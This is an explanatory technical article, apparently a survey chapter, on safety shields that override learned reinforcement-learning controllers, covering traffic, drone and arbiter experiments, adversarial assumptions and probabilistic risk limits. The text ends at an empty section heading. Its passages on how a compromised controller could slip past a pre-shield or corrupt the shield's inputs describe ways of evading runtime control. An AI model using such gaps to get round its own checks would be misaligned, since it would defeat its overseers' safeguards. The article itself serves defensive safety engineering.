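Another experiment tested how much the choice of training data matters. The network had a main east–west road with two junctions where farm roads joined it. Six controllers were each trained on a different traffic mix, with between 65% and 90% of the cars staying on the main road, and then tested on all six mixes. A shield with λ = 0.4 considerably narrowed the gap between the best and worst controllers. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% beat the one trained at 65% on every mix, including 65%, so the 65% controller was far from optimal even on its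 own training traffic. Avni and colleagues describe their training procedure as simple, so a shield could probably improve these controllers more than it could improve better ones.

In one experiment, the controller's training had lacked variety. It worked well for about half of the simulation, then reached a state from which it kept the main road on red permanently, and traffic in the city stopped. With the shield attached, 20 overrides in total got the controller out of this state and kept traffic flowing. A tester would have found the bug only by picking the right simulation and running it halfway through. Avni and colleagues used the quantitative shield from the previous experiment, so the recovery came from its penalty for unequal queues, not from a requirement that each direction eventually gets green.

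The remaining experiments added goals that the controller had never trained for. In a network with four junctions, the unshielded controller minimised waiting across the city but let long local queues form, which the fairness shield prevented. For bus priority, the model recorded the position of the first bus in each queue, so (0, 3, 0, 1) meant a bus third in line in the east and one at the front in the west. The behavioural score was the sum of these positions. At small λ, buses got through faster and other vehicles waited longer. Raising λ gradually reversed both effects.

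## What does the adversarial assumption guarantee, and what does it cost?

The proof that a shielded plant stays safe uses no facts about the learned controller. Written with its quantifiers, the result is

∃S ∀C ∀P: every run of S, C and P together satisfies φ.

If the starting state lies in the winning region, there is a shield S such that, for every controller C and every plant behaviour P within the model, the run satisfies the specification φ. Because the same shield works for every controller, engineers can build it before anyone has trained the controller and keep it when the controller changes. If "for every controller" came before "there is a shield", the statement would only mean that each controller has some shield that suits it, and engineers might need a new shield after every training step.

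"Every controller" means every rule, random or not, that picks a proposal from the history so far. This includes a controller in training, because its updates also depend on the history. If engineers replace the network after 10,000 steps, the old and new networks together still form one rule, so the replacement needs no new proof. The guarantee also covers a network that has corrupted weights or is controlled by an attacker, with no need to inspect it. It holds even if the attacker has a copy of the shield's table, because "every controller" includes those designed to defeat this shield.

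### Conditions of the guarantee

The theorem requires every action to pass through the shield. It does not cover an attacker who can also write directly to the drone's motors or to the shield's memory. With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm receives a list of forbidden actions and usually applies it inside its own software, where a compromised controller could ignore it. A check between the controller and the plant, as in a post-shield, prevents this. The controller may also crash and send nothing, so the shield has to treat a missing action as a possible proposal and supply a safe action itself.

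The shield's inputs must not depend on the controller, except through the effects of the controller's actions on the plant. If the network that flies a drone also estimates the drone's position for the shield, a fault in the network could corrupt both the proposed action and the position the shield uses to check it. The proof does not cover a vision system, even one separate from the controller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep the plant out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

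Finally, the model has to include every action that affects safety. The water tank's shield checks only the inlet valve. If the controller could also open a drain, the tank could run dry with the inlet open, and the proof would not apply.

### Why absolute safety gets the assumption free

Assuming the worst about the controller sounds expensive, but for absolute safety it costs nothing. Suppose a perfect controller could keep the plant safe forever from some state. A shield could then do the same by sending that controller's actions to the plant, whatever the real controller proposes. Conversely, if a shield can keep the plant safe despite the worst controller, a perfect controller could simply choose the actions that the shield would let through. Therefore

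∃S ∀C ∀P: the run is safe, if and only if ∃C ∀P: the run is safe.

The right-hand side is the classical synthesis problem, with a controller and an adversarial plant. Because the shield determines the final action, the winning region is the same for every controller.

The assumption doesn't make the shield block more actions either. In the kiln example, even the best possible controller would have to avoid "heat" when the kiln is warm.

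Safety shields are cautious because they treat the *plant* as an adversary. In one drone demonstration, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* models a second drone as trying to cause a collision. The guarantee then holds for any behaviour of the second drone, but the shield also rules out routes that would be harmless near an ordinary one. If other aircraft can behave very irregularly, there may be no safe action left, which is one reason to use shields that only limit the probability of harm.

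The argument also relies on the specification φ not restricting how often the shield intervenes. A shield that replaces every action satisfies φ as well as one that replaces none.

### When overrides have a cost

In the quantitative game of Avni and colleagues, overrides count against the shield, and the assumption about the controller can raise the average cost. In a constructed example of a traffic junction, λ = 0.4, so an override costs 0.4 and a congested step costs 0.6. Congestion lasts until the controller chooses the right light phase or the shield imposes it. The next step is free of congestion, and then the congestion returns. The table gives the average cost per step for three shields and three controllers.

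| Shield | Controller never clears | Controller clears in its second congested step | Controller clears at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| overrides at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| waits one step, then overrides | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| never overrides | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the controller never clears the junction, the best shield overrides at once. Each cycle is then a congested step with an override, followed by a free step, for an average of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 per step. Without overrides, every step is congested and the average is 0.6.

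A controller that clears the junction in its second congested step does better if the shield doesn't intervene. Its cycle has two congested steps and a free one, so its average cost is (0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. The shield that is optimal in the worst case overrides this controller in the first congested step, before it can clear the junction, so the average stays at 0.5. The adversarial assumption therefore raises the average cost by a quarter in this example.

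Waiting one step raises the average by about 0.03 if the controller never clears and lowers it by 0.1 if the controller clears in its second step. If these are the only two possibilities, waiting is the better choice in expectation if the second has a probability above 25%.

A shield with memory can avoid the trade-off in this example. It waits one step each time congestion occurs, until the controller first fails to clear the congestion in its second step. From then on, the shield always overrides immediately. If the controller never fails, the average cost is at most 0.4 per step. If it fails even once, the average after the switch is at most 0.5, and so is the long-run average, because the finite period before the switch does not affect it. This shield therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as the one that always overrides immediately, and a lower cost with the slower but competent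 controller. Its drawback is that a single late light phase in the first week makes immediate overrides permanent. The example also shows that a shield can be optimal against the worst controller without being a good choice for others.

### Assuming that errors are exceptions

Bloem and colleagues' original shields from 2015 assume that the controller they correct is less adversarial. They are *k-stabilizing*, which means that after the controller produces an output that leads out of the winning region, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the error.

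The choice of correction affects how long the shield deviates from the controller. Suppose both lights at the junction of the highway and the farm road are red, and the controller proposes turning both green. If the shield turns only the farm road's light green and the controller proposes green for the highway in the next step, the shield has to deviate again, because green must not pass directly from one road to the other. If the shield had kept both lights red, it could have accepted the controller's next proposal, and the deviation would have lasted one step.

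A wrong output from the controller does not reveal which correct output was intended. The synthesis algorithm therefore tracks every state that a correct output could have led to. It then solves a game in which the shield must always satisfy the specification and must repeatedly stop deviating from the controller's output. The winning strategy gives the smallest possible *k*. The game can grow exponentially with the size of the specification automaton, but its size does not depend on the controller's complexity.

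The limit of *k* steps applies after each error, so a controller that errs at every step can still keep the shield active indefinitely. For some specifications, no finite *k* exists. In tests, three of nine sets of requirements for a bus arbiter (a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection) had no k-stabilizing shield.

*Admissible shields* cover the remaining cases by combining two assumptions about the controller. Where the shield can force the deviation to end within some number of steps, it treats the controller as an adversary and guarantees the smallest such number. Elsewhere, it assumes cooperation and picks the correction from which the deviation could end soonest if the controller and the inputs were favourable. The output satisfies the safety specification in both modes, whatever the controller does. If the cooperative assumption is wrong, the shield stays in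 control for longer, perhaps forever.

An optional variant assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs before the shield has recovered from the first, this variant enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the specification but no longer tries to hand back control. The assumption made some shields much smaller and faster to compute, but it did not significantly speed up synthesis for the bus arbiter.

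### Estimating the controller instead

Pranger and colleagues drop the adversary and treat the controller as part of a random environment. Each state of their traffic model consists of the four queue lengths and the controller's current command. The model gives the joint probability of the next queue lengths and command. Only the shield makes choices, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary MDP.

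They estimate these probabilities while the system runs. For each state and each action of the shield, the program keeps a number for every possible next state. After each observation, it multiplies these numbers by a factor below 1, so that older observations lose influence, and adds 1 to the number for the state that occurred. A state's estimated probability is its number divided by the total. In one of their examples, there are 162 next states, each starting at 1, and the factor is 0.9. A single observation raises the estimate for the observed state from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

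Giving up the worst case makes synthesis much faster:

| Cut-off for each queue | Controller as adversary | Controller as part of an MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 9 | 632 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 | over 900 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| 30 | not listed | 15.5 seconds |

The two programs also use different solution methods, so the adversarial assumption doesn't account for the whole difference. Pranger and colleagues report that the two kinds of shield performed equally well. This is plausible if the controllers in the comparison behaved nothing like adversaries.

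Speed also makes it practical to replace the shield during operation. After 500 seconds at a simulated junction, the traffic shifted until 65% of cars came along one road. The controller kept switching the lights every 20 seconds. Pranger and colleagues computed a new shield every 500 seconds, and the shields eventually reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. They found a similar effect in a model of part of Helsinki, where they blocked a section of highway and placed shields at six junctions.

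The MDP shield offers no guarantee if the controller departs from its estimated behaviour. In the constructed junction above, the shield could learn that the controller clears congestion in its second step, and reduce the cost by 0.1 per step by not intervening. If a retrained network then stopped clearing the junction, the cost would rise to 0.6 until the next update. In most of their experiments, Pranger and colleagues used a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9, so once the initial values have faded, the latest observation of a state and action makes up 70% of the estimate. This lets the shield adapt quickly, but it also soon erases evidence of a rare mistake.

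### Why liveness is different

For a safety property, the shield can wait until the last safe moment and then block an action. A liveness property, such as a drone eventually reaching its destination, has no such moment, because the shield could always wait one more step. A shield that strictly minimizes interference would therefore never take over, even if the drone circled forever.

A shield can still give a guarantee for every controller if it may force actions. For example, it can let the controller fly the drone freely for an hour and then steer it to its destination. But no such shield interferes least, since another could always wait longer, so someone has to decide how long to wait. If the shield may not force actions, the guarantee needs an assumption about the controller, such as that its random exploration eventually tries every permitted action.

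A safety shield can violate a liveness property that the controller satisfies on its own. Suppose an arbiter responds to every request by granting two resources at once, but the safety specification requires exactly one grant per request. A shield that always grants only the second resource is safe and deviates from the arbiter for only one step at a time. But the first resource is then never granted, although the arbiter alone would grant it at every request.

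*Liveness-preserving* shields exclude this because their outputs must satisfy the liveness properties if the controller's own outputs do. In the example, the shield could alternate between the two resources. But if the arbiter never tried to grant the first resource, the shield would not have to grant it either.

### Steering a learned policy towards a goal

*Follow the STARs* handles the question of when to intervene by intervening gradually, through changes to the policy's action probabilities. These changes follow a *strategy template*, which an algorithm computes in advance from the specification and the graph of possible moves. A template contains three kinds of rules:

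- The controller must never take certain unsafe actions.
- It may take certain other actions only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking at least one action from a given group there.

The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It lowers the probability of an action of the second kind each time the controller takes it. For the third rule, it counts the visits to the relevant states since the controller last took an action from the group. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter γ, adds the result to the probability of the actions in the group, and rescales all probabilities so they sum to 1. It then removes any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold θ or below.

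With invented numbers, suppose a drone regularly passes a charging station, where its policy flies on with probability 0.9 and charges with probability 0.1. Let γ = 0.2 and θ = 0.05. After *n* visits without charging, the probability of charging is

(0.1 + 0.2*n*) / (1 + 0.2*n*).

It rises to 55% after five such visits and 82% after twenty. After 85 visits, the probability of flying on has dropped to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the drone must charge on its next visit. With γ = 1, this happens after 17 visits. The count resets to zero once the drone charges.

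The main theorem covers every policy that gives each action some positive probability, and any other policy meets this condition after a small random change. Every run of the shielded policy that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification. A variant for random plants guarantees this with probability 1. The guarantee therefore does not require a controller designed to reach the goal. It does require the correct graph of possible moves, but not their probabilities.

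Shielding again interferes with the policy, and γ controls how much. For histories of any fixed length that can still lead to success, γ and θ can be set so that shielding lowers their probability by no more than a chosen amount, however small. If the specification can be satisfied from every state, the shielded policy can also come arbitrarily close to the original discounted reward. The corresponding result for average reward also requires, roughly, that the controller can keep moving between all the model's states forever and that doing so satisfies the specification. Small values of γ give these results but can leave very long gaps between the required visits.

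Experiments with a robot on 383 random grids show this trade-off. The robot had learned to collect rewards, and the shield made it return to a separate target region. Raising γ increased visits to the target and reduced the rewards collected, and the loss was greater when the rewards were far from the target. Simply making the policy more random did not raise visits above a very low level. The experiments do not include the quantitative shields of Avni and colleagues, whose tool was not publicly available.

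The most striking result has no formal guarantee. In the simulation game LunarLander, a policy had learned to land safely but not to aim for the landing pad, which appeared at a random position. The shield used a 60 × 60 grid of positions and the crude assumption that each thruster command moves the lander by one cell. The real state has eight dimensions, including speeds that the grid omits. The results over 200 random starts were as follows:

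| Policy | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety shield only | 31% | 8,082 |
| shield for safety and liveness | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but did not direct it there. The remaining 13% of failures show why the crude grid cannot support a proof. If the model allows behaviour that the real system does not have, a safety shield only becomes more cautious, but a liveness shield may rely on a route that does not exist. *Follow the STARs* therefore calls for abstractions that overestimate what can go wrong and underestimate what the controller can achieve, and leaves them to future work.

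### When a hostile plant makes the goal impossible

Liveness also makes it harder to treat the plant as an adversary. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) studies this problem for complete strategies, without a separate learned controller. In its example, a cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. An adversary can open each door while the robot is far away and close it as the robot arrives. Every door then opens infinitely often, but the robot never gets through. No strategy succeeds against such doors, although real doors do not behave this way.

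The specification in this example is in *GR(1)* form, which requires each of several goals to come true again and again if each of several assumptions about the plant does. A standard strategy may give up all its goals as soon as one assumption fails, so if a single door stays locked, the robot no longer has to clean any room.

Krishna and colleagues replace the adversary with a plant that satisfies two conditions. First, the set of doors that keep opening must not depend on the robot's strategy, as long as the robot does not block any doors itself. Second, for any fixed strategy, the time between two openings of the same door must have a limit, though the robot need not know it. Their algorithm computes in advance the best strategy for every possible set of working doors, which is 1,024 strategies for ten doors.

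While the robot runs, a monitor for each door estimates the probability that the door will keep opening. No finite observation can prove whether it will, but the estimate can still converge to the truth, because under the second condition a working door cannot stay shut for longer and longer periods. At each step the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that work. This can take exponentially long in theory, but took at most a few hundred steps in their tests.

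*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to shields themselves. The shield detects when the plant violates one of the assumptions in a GR(1) specification. A program that learns logical rules from examples then repairs the specification, and weakens the goals only if they have become unachievable. In two case studies, a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, controllers with this shield kept a near-optimal reward and complied fully with the specification. After a repair, however, compliance means satisfying the new specification, which may be weaker than the one the engineers wrote.

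*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the adversary the narrower role of choosing the plant's transition probabilities, to allow for errors in the model.

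## Can a shield keep the probability of harm below a limit?

On some plants, no action is certain to be safe. A safety shield has to rule out every possible crash, however unlikely, so if a strong gust can hit a drone at any moment, the shield has to keep the drone away from all buildings. If the drone starts next to a building, no safety shield exists. An engineer may still accept the flight if the probability of a crash is at most 1%.

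To express such a limit, the plant model needs its probabilities back, so the plant is an MDP again instead of an opponent. The requirement is

P(the run ever reaches a harmful state) ≤ ν,

where ν is the limit. The learned controller can still propose anything.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, start from the risk of each single action. For an action *a* in a state *s*, they compute val(*s*, *a*), the probability of eventual harm if the controller takes *a* and then behaves as safely as possible. Their *δ-shield* allows *a* if

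δ · val(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest val(*s*, *b*) of any action *b*.

The parameter δ ranges from 0, where the shield allows every action, to 1, where it allows only the safest ones. At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%.

The safest action always passes this test, so the controller always has an action available, whereas a fixed threshold could block every action in a state where all of them are dangerous. But the relative test can be too lax or too strict. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, as a safety shield would.

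The plants that Jansen and colleagues study contain other moving agents, such as the cars around an autonomous taxi. A program counts how often each agent takes each exit from a place and uses these shares as probabilities. It keeps separate counts for different rough positions of the taxi, such as "near, to the north". The paper calls these agents "adversaries", although they move at random in the model and don't try to cause harm. The safety model leaves out which passengers are still waiting, because tracking each one would double the number of states. In the experiments, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. In the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse, shielded controllers caused fewer violations than unshielded ones and performed better.

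Another kind of probabilistic shield allows an action if the controller can still keep the probability of harm within the next *h* steps below a fixed limit. If no action qualifies, it allows only the safest one. A small *h* saves computation but leaves out dangers further ahead.

### How small risks add up

Neither kind of shield keeps the total risk of a run below a limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small abstract model, which can be read as a drone flight. The drone has to pass two buildings and then land. At each building it can take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or a detour with no risk. The landing fails with probability 0.1 whatever the controller does. Suppose the limit for the whole flight is 0.2.

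| At the first building | At the second building | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 0.1 |
| shortcut | detour | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| detour | shortcut | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

At the first building, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 if the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards. A shield that applies the limit of 0.2 at every step therefore allows it. If the drone survives, it reaches the second building, where the shortcut again has a risk of 0.19 from that point on, so the shield allows it too. The total risk of taking both shortcuts is 0.271, which is above the limit. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 also allows both shortcuts, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below the lowest possible risk of 0.1.

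Over longer runs the excess can be much larger. If a shield looks one step ahead and allows a 1% risk each time, a controller that takes the full risk at each of 100 steps causes harm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Safety shields allow zero risk at every step, so their total risk is also zero.

In the drone example, the shield only needs to store whether the drone took the shortcut at the first building. If it did, the shield can keep to the limit by blocking the shortcut at the second. But in general, even a shield that stores the full history cannot enforce the limit without blocking some controllers that would have met it.

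### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

Heck and colleagues prove this for a very broad definition of a shield. The controller's proposal in each step is a *choice*, a probability for each available action. A *history* lists the states so far, the choices that the shield sent to the plant, and the actions drawn from them. A shield is any function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns a choice:

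shield(history, proposed choice) = executed choice.

The function can be arbitrarily complicated and may use the plant's exact probabilities, but it must still be the same for every controller.

A controller is *safe* if, on its own, it causes harm with probability at most ν. A shield *allows* a controller if it never changes any of its choices. Heck and colleagues then define two guarantees, which correspond to the correctness and minimum interference of Alshiekh and colleagues:

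- **Strong safety:** whatever the controller, the shielded plant reaches harm with probability at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every safe controller.

When the limit ν is 0, the ordinary safety shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a plant with five states and no loops for which no shield has both.

### The proof with a coin

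The plant tosses a fair coin, and the controller then sees the result and chooses between a safe action and a fatal one. The limit is 0.5. Three controllers are enough for the proof:

| Controller | After heads | After tails | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads-only | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| tails-only | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| always-fatal | fatal | fatal | 1 |

The heads-only and tails-only controllers are both safe, since each causes harm with a probability of exactly 0.5, which meets the limit. A strongly permissive shield must leave both unchanged, so it must allow the fatal action after heads and after tails. It then also leaves the always-fatal controller unchanged, and harm is certain. To be strongly safe, the shield would have to change the fatal action after at least one of the two outcomes, and so interfere with a safe controller.

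After heads, the heads-only controller and the always-fatal controller have produced the same history and propose the same action. They differ only in what they would have done after tails. The run contains no information about that, so more memory or computing power would not help a shield distinguish them.

The same argument works for other limits if a random step comes before the coin toss. For a limit of 0.1, this step could lead straight to harm with probability 0.05, to the coin with probability 0.1, and to a safe end otherwise. If the controller causes harm with probability *q* after reaching the coin, the total probability of harm is 0.05 + 0.1*q*. This is within the limit exactly when *q* is at most 0.5, which is the original problem.

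A program with a copy of the controller could work out what the controller would do after tails, but it would no longer be one shield for all controllers.

### Why the adversarial assumption now has a price

For absolute safety, a shield can assume the worst about the controller without blocking more actions than necessary. With a limit on probability, the fatal action after heads is acceptable from a controller that takes it only after heads, but not from one that always takes it. A shield that has to be safe for both must treat the first controller as if it might be the second.

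The union argument used in supervisory control to prove that a most permissive supervisor exists also fails here. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that allows two controllers must also allow every mixture of them, meaning any controller that behaves like one or the other on each history. The heads-only and tails-only controllers are both safe, but one mixture of them is the always-fatal controller, which is unsafe.

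A single altered choice on one possible history is enough to violate strong permissiveness, so the theorem doesn't imply that safe shields must intervene often. It also doesn't rule out shields that keep one guarantee in full and weaken the other.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues construct two such shields. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have behaved as safely as possible on the branches that the run did not take, and the *pessimistic shield* assumes that it would have behaved as dangerously as possible there.

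The optimistic shield keeps a running total called *incurred risk*. Let V_min(*s*) be the lowest probability of harm that any controller can achieve from state *s*, and Q_min(*s*, *d*) the lowest it can achieve after making choice *d* there. Each step adds

(probability of the path so far) × (Q_min(*s*, *d*) − V_min(*s*)).

The bracket measures how much riskier the choice is than the safest one. The path probability appears because a risk on a rarely taken path adds little to the total. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk, including the risk from that choice, is at most ν − V_min(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state.

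In the drone example, the lowest possible risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the budget is 0.1. Suppose the controller takes the shortcut at the first building with probability 0.5. Then

incurred risk = 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045.

This is within the budget, so the optimistic shield allows the choice.

The pessimistic shield works from the other end. It adds up *incurred safety*, which measures how much safer the controller has been than the most dangerous one possible. Here V_max(*s*) is the highest probability of harm from *s*, and Q_max(*s*, *d*) the highest after choice *d*. Each step adds

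(probability of the path so far) × (V_max(*s*) − Q_max(*s*, *d*)).

The shield allows a choice only if the total is at least V_max(*s*₀) − ν. For the drone, the highest possible risk is 0.271, so the controller has to accumulate at least 0.071. If it takes the shortcut at the first building with probability 0.5 and the worst happens afterwards, its risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is

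0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405,

which is too little, so the pessimistic shield blocks the choice and sends the drone on the detour. The detour brings the incurred safety to 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. That is more than required, so the shield then allows the shortcut at the second building, for a total risk of 0.19.

The optimistic shield can let the same controller exceed the limit. Suppose the controller always takes the shortcut at the second building. If it also took the shortcut at the first, the path so far has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the new choice adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 to the incurred risk, for a total of 0.0855. If it took the detour at the first, the new choice adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the drone crashes with probability 0.2305, which is above the limit of 0.2, because each total leaves out the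 extra risk that the controller takes on the other path.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that along any single path, some safe controller could have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, so it intervenes only if some unsafe controller could have made the same choices. On the coin plant, the optimistic shield allows the always-fatal controller, while the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action on both sides.

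Of the two shields, then, only the pessimistic one extends the adversarial view of the controller to probabilities. At ν = 0, both coincide with the ordinary safety shield. The δ-shield in general has neither weak guarantee. For any limit and any δ strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct one plant where the δ-shield blocks a controller even though nothing could exceed the limit, and another where it allows an action that already breaks the limit.

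### Saturated shields

A shield can be safe without blocking the fatal action after both heads and tails. If it allowed the action after heads and blocked it after tails, the probability of harm would still be at most 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield *saturated* if it could not allow any other controller without losing strong safety.

The coin plant has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, one of them allows the controller to choose the fatal action with probability up to *p* after heads and up to 1 − *p* after tails. The worst controller then causes harm with probability

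0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The shield allows the heads-only controller at *p* = 1 and the tails-only controller at *p* = 0, but it allows neither at *p* = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to decide where the controller may take risks, just as someone has to decide how long a liveness shield waits.

For every finite MDP and every limit that some controller can meet, a saturated shield exists. Every saturated shield allows all the choices that the pessimistic shield allows. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield allows it, which is why it is too permissive to be safe.

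### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

The proof that saturated shields exist doesn't show how to compute one for plants with loops. Heck and colleagues instead build a shield step by step from a log of the controller's behaviour, so that it uses the permitted risk to allow the risky actions this controller tends to choose.

The *offline construction* starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the log, which records histories and the controller's choice after each. For each entry, the algorithm tentatively allows the choice and computes the highest probability of harm that any controller could now cause. The algorithm keeps the entry if this probability is at most ν and drops it otherwise.

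On the coin plant, if "fatal after heads" comes first in the log, the algorithm accepts it, and the worst-case probability of harm rises to 0.5. Adding "fatal after tails" would raise it to 1, so the algorithm rejects that entry. If the log listed them in the opposite order, the algorithm would accept "fatal after tails" and reject "fatal after heads". Useless entries early in a log can use up risk that better entries need later. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one but may never reach saturation in finite time.

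The *online construction* needs no log. It also starts by allowing only the safest actions, and it records what the controller proposes during an *episode*, one complete run from the start. After the episode, it updates the shield with those proposals. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the controller proposes it, and may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating after every step would make the shield unsafe, although it would let the shield allow an acceptable choice at once. If the coin showed heads, "fatal after heads" alone would count as acceptable and the shield would allow it. The same would happen with "fatal after tails" if the coin showed tails. Each update would be correct, yet the shield would allow the always-fatal controller's choice in every run. The shield therefore has to fix which choices it will allow before the coin is tossed.

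The limit applies to each episode separately, so a controller that trains for 1,000 episodes under a limit of 1% may cause harm in 10 of them on average without violating the guarantee.

### Experiments with the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone deliveries of different sizes, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. One controller, called "greedy", pursued the reward without regard for safety. The following table shows its results under a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of harm, then the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed. The *additive* δ-shield limits an action's risk to a fixed amount above the safest action's risk, instead of a multiple of that risk.

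| Task | No shield | Safety shield | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| battery | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
| small drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| large drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

The safety shield blocks nearly all of the greedy controller's choices in the corridor. The constructed shields allow far more and stay within the limit in every task. The δ-shield never intervenes in the battery task or the small drone task and exceeds the limit in both. In the large drone task it results in less harm and fewer blocked choices than the constructed shields, but it does not guarantee this.

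The simple shields were of little practical use. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the safety shield. The optimistic shield blocked very little, and in the large drone task with the greedy controller it let the probability of harm reach 59%.

Even safe controllers lose some freedom under a shield. In the small drone task, the "timid" controller, which had learned to prefer safe choices, caused harm with a probability of only 1.4% without a shield. Under a limit of 20%, the offline shield still blocked about 14% of its choices. Some of this blocking may be due to the limited log, since the offline shields used one million recorded steps.

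Shields that remember whole histories are slow to generalise, because what they learn about one history does not apply to another that leads to the same state. Heck and colleagues therefore tried *memoryless* shields, which use only the current state. In the battery task, with a controller that acted at random, the memoryless shield allowed every choice under the 20% limit, while the offline shield with memory allowed 84%. In the corridor and drone tasks, the memoryless shield was often much stricter than the shield with memory.

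In all four tasks, some controller could avoid harm entirely, so the experiments don't test the case where a probabilistic limit is unavoidable. A safety shield was already available for these tasks, and the new shields were more permissive than it was. The controllers were also fixed, so the results don't show how well a constructed shield would work as a controller changed during learning.

### Making the controller divide up the risk

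Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already presented a shield that seems to do what the theorem rules out. They prove that the shielded controller always stays within the limit and that the best safe controller remains available. Their method changes the task the controller learns.

They add a number between 0 and 1 to the plant's state, the *safety level q*, which is the probability of harm that the controller may still cause from there on. At the start, *q* equals the limit. In each step, the controller chooses an action and also a safety level *q*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

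- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must be at most *q*.
- Each *q*(*s*′) must be at least β(*s*′), an upper estimate of the lowest probability of harm that any controller can achieve from *s*′.

When the plant moves to a state, the level that the controller assigned to that state becomes the new *q*.

In the drone example, *q* starts at 0.2. If the drone takes the shortcut at the first building, it crashes with probability 0.1, and a crash has level 1. The level *q*′ at the second building must therefore satisfy

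0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q*′ ≤ 0.2,

which means *q*′ can be at most 0.111. The shortcut at the second building would need a level of 0.19, so the shield rules it out as a certain choice. The controller may still take it with a probability of up to about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. If the drone takes the detour at the first building, it can keep its level of 0.2, and the shortcut at the second building is then available without restriction.

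The safety proof uses the shield's first condition, which ensures that the expected level never rises above its starting value, itself at most the limit. A harmful state always has level 1, because its lowest probability of harm is 1. If the run reached harmful states with a probability above the limit, those states alone would push the expected level above the limit, contradicting the first condition.

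The estimate β must not be lower than the true risk. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a risk of zero for every state that is not itself harmful and raises the estimates step by step, so stopping early gives estimates that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also computes an upper bound. An estimate that is slightly too high keeps the shield safe but may exclude some good controllers. They prove that the reward lost this way shrinks to zero as the estimate gets more accurate, provided some controller has a risk strictly below the limit.

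The method was tested on six tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, a controller has to cross a 20 × 20 grid with lava, where 4% of its moves go in a random direction. The shortest route runs past the lava. Under a limit of 1%, the shielded controller learned to cross by a bridge instead, though it took much longer to learn than an unshielded one that ignored the danger. In all six tasks, the shielded controller stayed within the limit throughout training. It also collected more reward than controllers from two standard methods that account for the limit during training but have no shield.

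### Is this compatible with the impossibility theorem?

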